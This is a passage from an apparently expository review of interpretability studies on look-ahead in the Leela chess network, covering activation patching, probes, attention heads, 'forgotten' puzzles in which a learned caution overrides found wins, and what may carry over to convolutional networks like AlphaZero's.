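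In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives mate on h4. The researchers tested whether Leela represents the third move, rook to h4, when it chooses the first. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 in which Leela finds every move of the solution, the opponent's reply is easy to predict, and a small convolutional network with 390,000 weights gives each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%. For each puzzle, they made one small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoils the solution for Leela but hardly affects the small network's output. Patching then shows where Leela stores information that the small network lacks.

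The effect is largest at the altered square in early layers, at the target square of the third move (h4) in middle layers, and at the target square of the first move (g6) in late layers. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any of the 61 other squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce it from 50% to 37%.

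One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry the information back from the third move to the first. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which determine how much information each square takes from every other, and the network has about 1.5 million such entries in total. Zeroing only the entry that connects the two target squares in this head lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

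Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could show what the rook will attack from its new square. Blocking the information that leaves this square through the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the best evidence that h4 matters because of a rook that isn't there yet, not just because it is an important square.

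The best-known result is that a probe can identify the target square of the third move with 92% accuracy. If h(y) is the list of numbers at square y and t is the target of the first move, the probe gives each square the score

h(y)ᵀ A h(t) + c,

where A is a fitted matrix and c a constant, and picks the square with the highest score. The same probe reaches 15% on a network with random weights. But 92% isn't a rate for chess in general. The puzzles are ones that Leela solves, with a nearly forced reply, and they make up 2.5% of the original collection. A random network is also a low bar, because a trained network might rank natural follow-ups highly without computing the line. Probing the small convolutional network that fails these puzzles would have been a stricter comparison.

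### Longer lines and other types of position

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved. Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) therefore sorts the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The head in layer 12 matters most when the reply captures on the first move's target square and the third move goes to a different square. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

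Cruz also extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh plies, the winning side's third and fourth moves. Patching the target square of the fifth-ply move has a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. Probes for the seventh-ply move have low accuracy, though still above that for a random network, and Cruz takes this to be near the limit of the look-ahead. Probes can decode the opponent's moves to some extent, but patching the squares of those moves has no significant effect when they differ from the other squares in the line.

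Another experiment used 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Cruz reports that disrupting the squares of one line often leads the network to choose the other, and concludes that the network considers several lines. The switch by itself is weak evidence for this. Because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, any network with two good candidate moves will tend to pick the second when something lowers the probability of the first.

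*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the network evaluates candidate moves separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues approximated every layer of the newer Leela network BT4 with sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They removed features one at a time to find the 100 that most affect each candidate move. For the two most probable moves in a position, the overlap between these sets averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. When one move was clearly more probable than the other, the sets shared only about three. Because these moves are alternatives for the next move, the result doesn't show that the network compares what would happen several plies later.

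### When the network finds a move and plays another

If look-ahead determined Leela's choice of move, the network should rarely miss a short forced win that it has already found. Sandmann and colleagues (2025) examined puzzles that a middle layer solves but the final output gets wrong. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves.

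Signs of look-ahead also appear in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target has an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and the probe identifies it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the single entry in the layer-12 head matters more than the head's other 4,095 entries combined.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally but that a learned preference for safe play overrides it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The main causal evidence is their steering experiment, in which reducing this preference restored most of the lost solutions.

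Some of the forgotten solutions may never have come from look-ahead. More than three quarters of the correct moves are captures, and about as many give check. Early and middle layers tend to favour such moves, so they will sometimes find the right one by chance. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, and only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, replaces it. An early lucky guess would seldom last that long. However, the solution does not always depend on the look-ahead pathway to stay in first place. Among puzzles where patching detects look-ahead and the solution ranks first just before the last layer, removing the entry in the layer-12 head displaced the solution in 29.9%.

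The training target doesn't explain the mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. In 97.0% of cases, the value head also rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Caution probably helps in most training games and carries over to rare positions where it hurts. The final layer does improve the engine's results on puzzles that the network solves.

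Lin and colleagues give an example that looks similar. White can give mate in one by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2 raises the probability to 91.7%. The researchers attribute the hesitation to the network overrating defensive considerations, but their interventions on the intermediate steps had much smaller effects. Suppressing a feature for queen exchanges, which they consider part of the cause, added just 3.6 percentage points, so most of the pawn's effect remains unexplained.

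The two readings are compatible if look-ahead is only one of several influences on the output. Leela represents the next few moves of some forcing lines, and this raises the probability of the first move. Other influences, including a preference for safety, can outweigh this effect. The network may therefore not play a winning line even when a probe finds it in the activations.

### What carries over to plain convolutional networks

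Training gives AlphaZero's network and Leela's transformer much the same incentive to look ahead. Both receive the board as planes, and both learn to imitate a search whose visit counts depend on lines many plies deep. The Sokoban studies also show that 3×3 convolutions can build a route, and they may show that ordinary residual blocks can do so without recurrence.

Attention can link any two squares in one layer, while a convolutional network may need four blocks to pass information between the most distant squares, so twenty blocks allow five such transfers in sequence. To find the rook mate after a knight sacrifice, the network has to connect the rook with h4, h4 with the enemy king, and the result with the knight. These three connections fit within twenty blocks, but a seven-ply line between distant squares probably would not. Leela's transformer also receives, for each square, a list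 of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, which a convolutional network must learn from its games. If AlphaZero's network looks ahead, it should therefore do so over fewer plies than Leela's, and better when the pieces involved are close together.

The Sokoban path channels may not carry over to chess either. Sokoban has no opponent, and each push moves one box by one square, so marks on a single board can describe a whole plan. In chess, the third move may be possible only because the reply has opened a file, so the network would have to represent the current position separately from the one two plies later. Ladders in Go are closer to Sokoban because the chase advances in small steps along a predictable path, but the channels in Leela Zero that seem to trace this path had no effect on its choice of move.

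Researchers looking for future moves in AlphaZero would also have to look in different places than in Leela. Leela's transformer computes a move's score from its starting and target squares, and Lin and colleagues found that the features that matter for a move concentrate on these two squares in the deeper layers. AlphaZero's policy head lists moves only under their starting squares, so information about the third move might travel to the first move's starting square, and patching only target squares could miss it.

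None of these studies patched or probed a convolutional chess network for the later moves of a line. Jenner and colleagues used a convolutional network only to select puzzles, and the other Leela networks in which Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles are also transformers. McGrath and colleagues' probe for mate threats comes close, but it detects whether the opponent has a mate, not which moves the network predicts. The tests on Leela's transformer used mainly tactical puzzles, so they don't show how much look-ahead contributes in quiet positions. They also don't show whether look-ahead accounts for any of the transformer's lead over convolutional networks of the same size.
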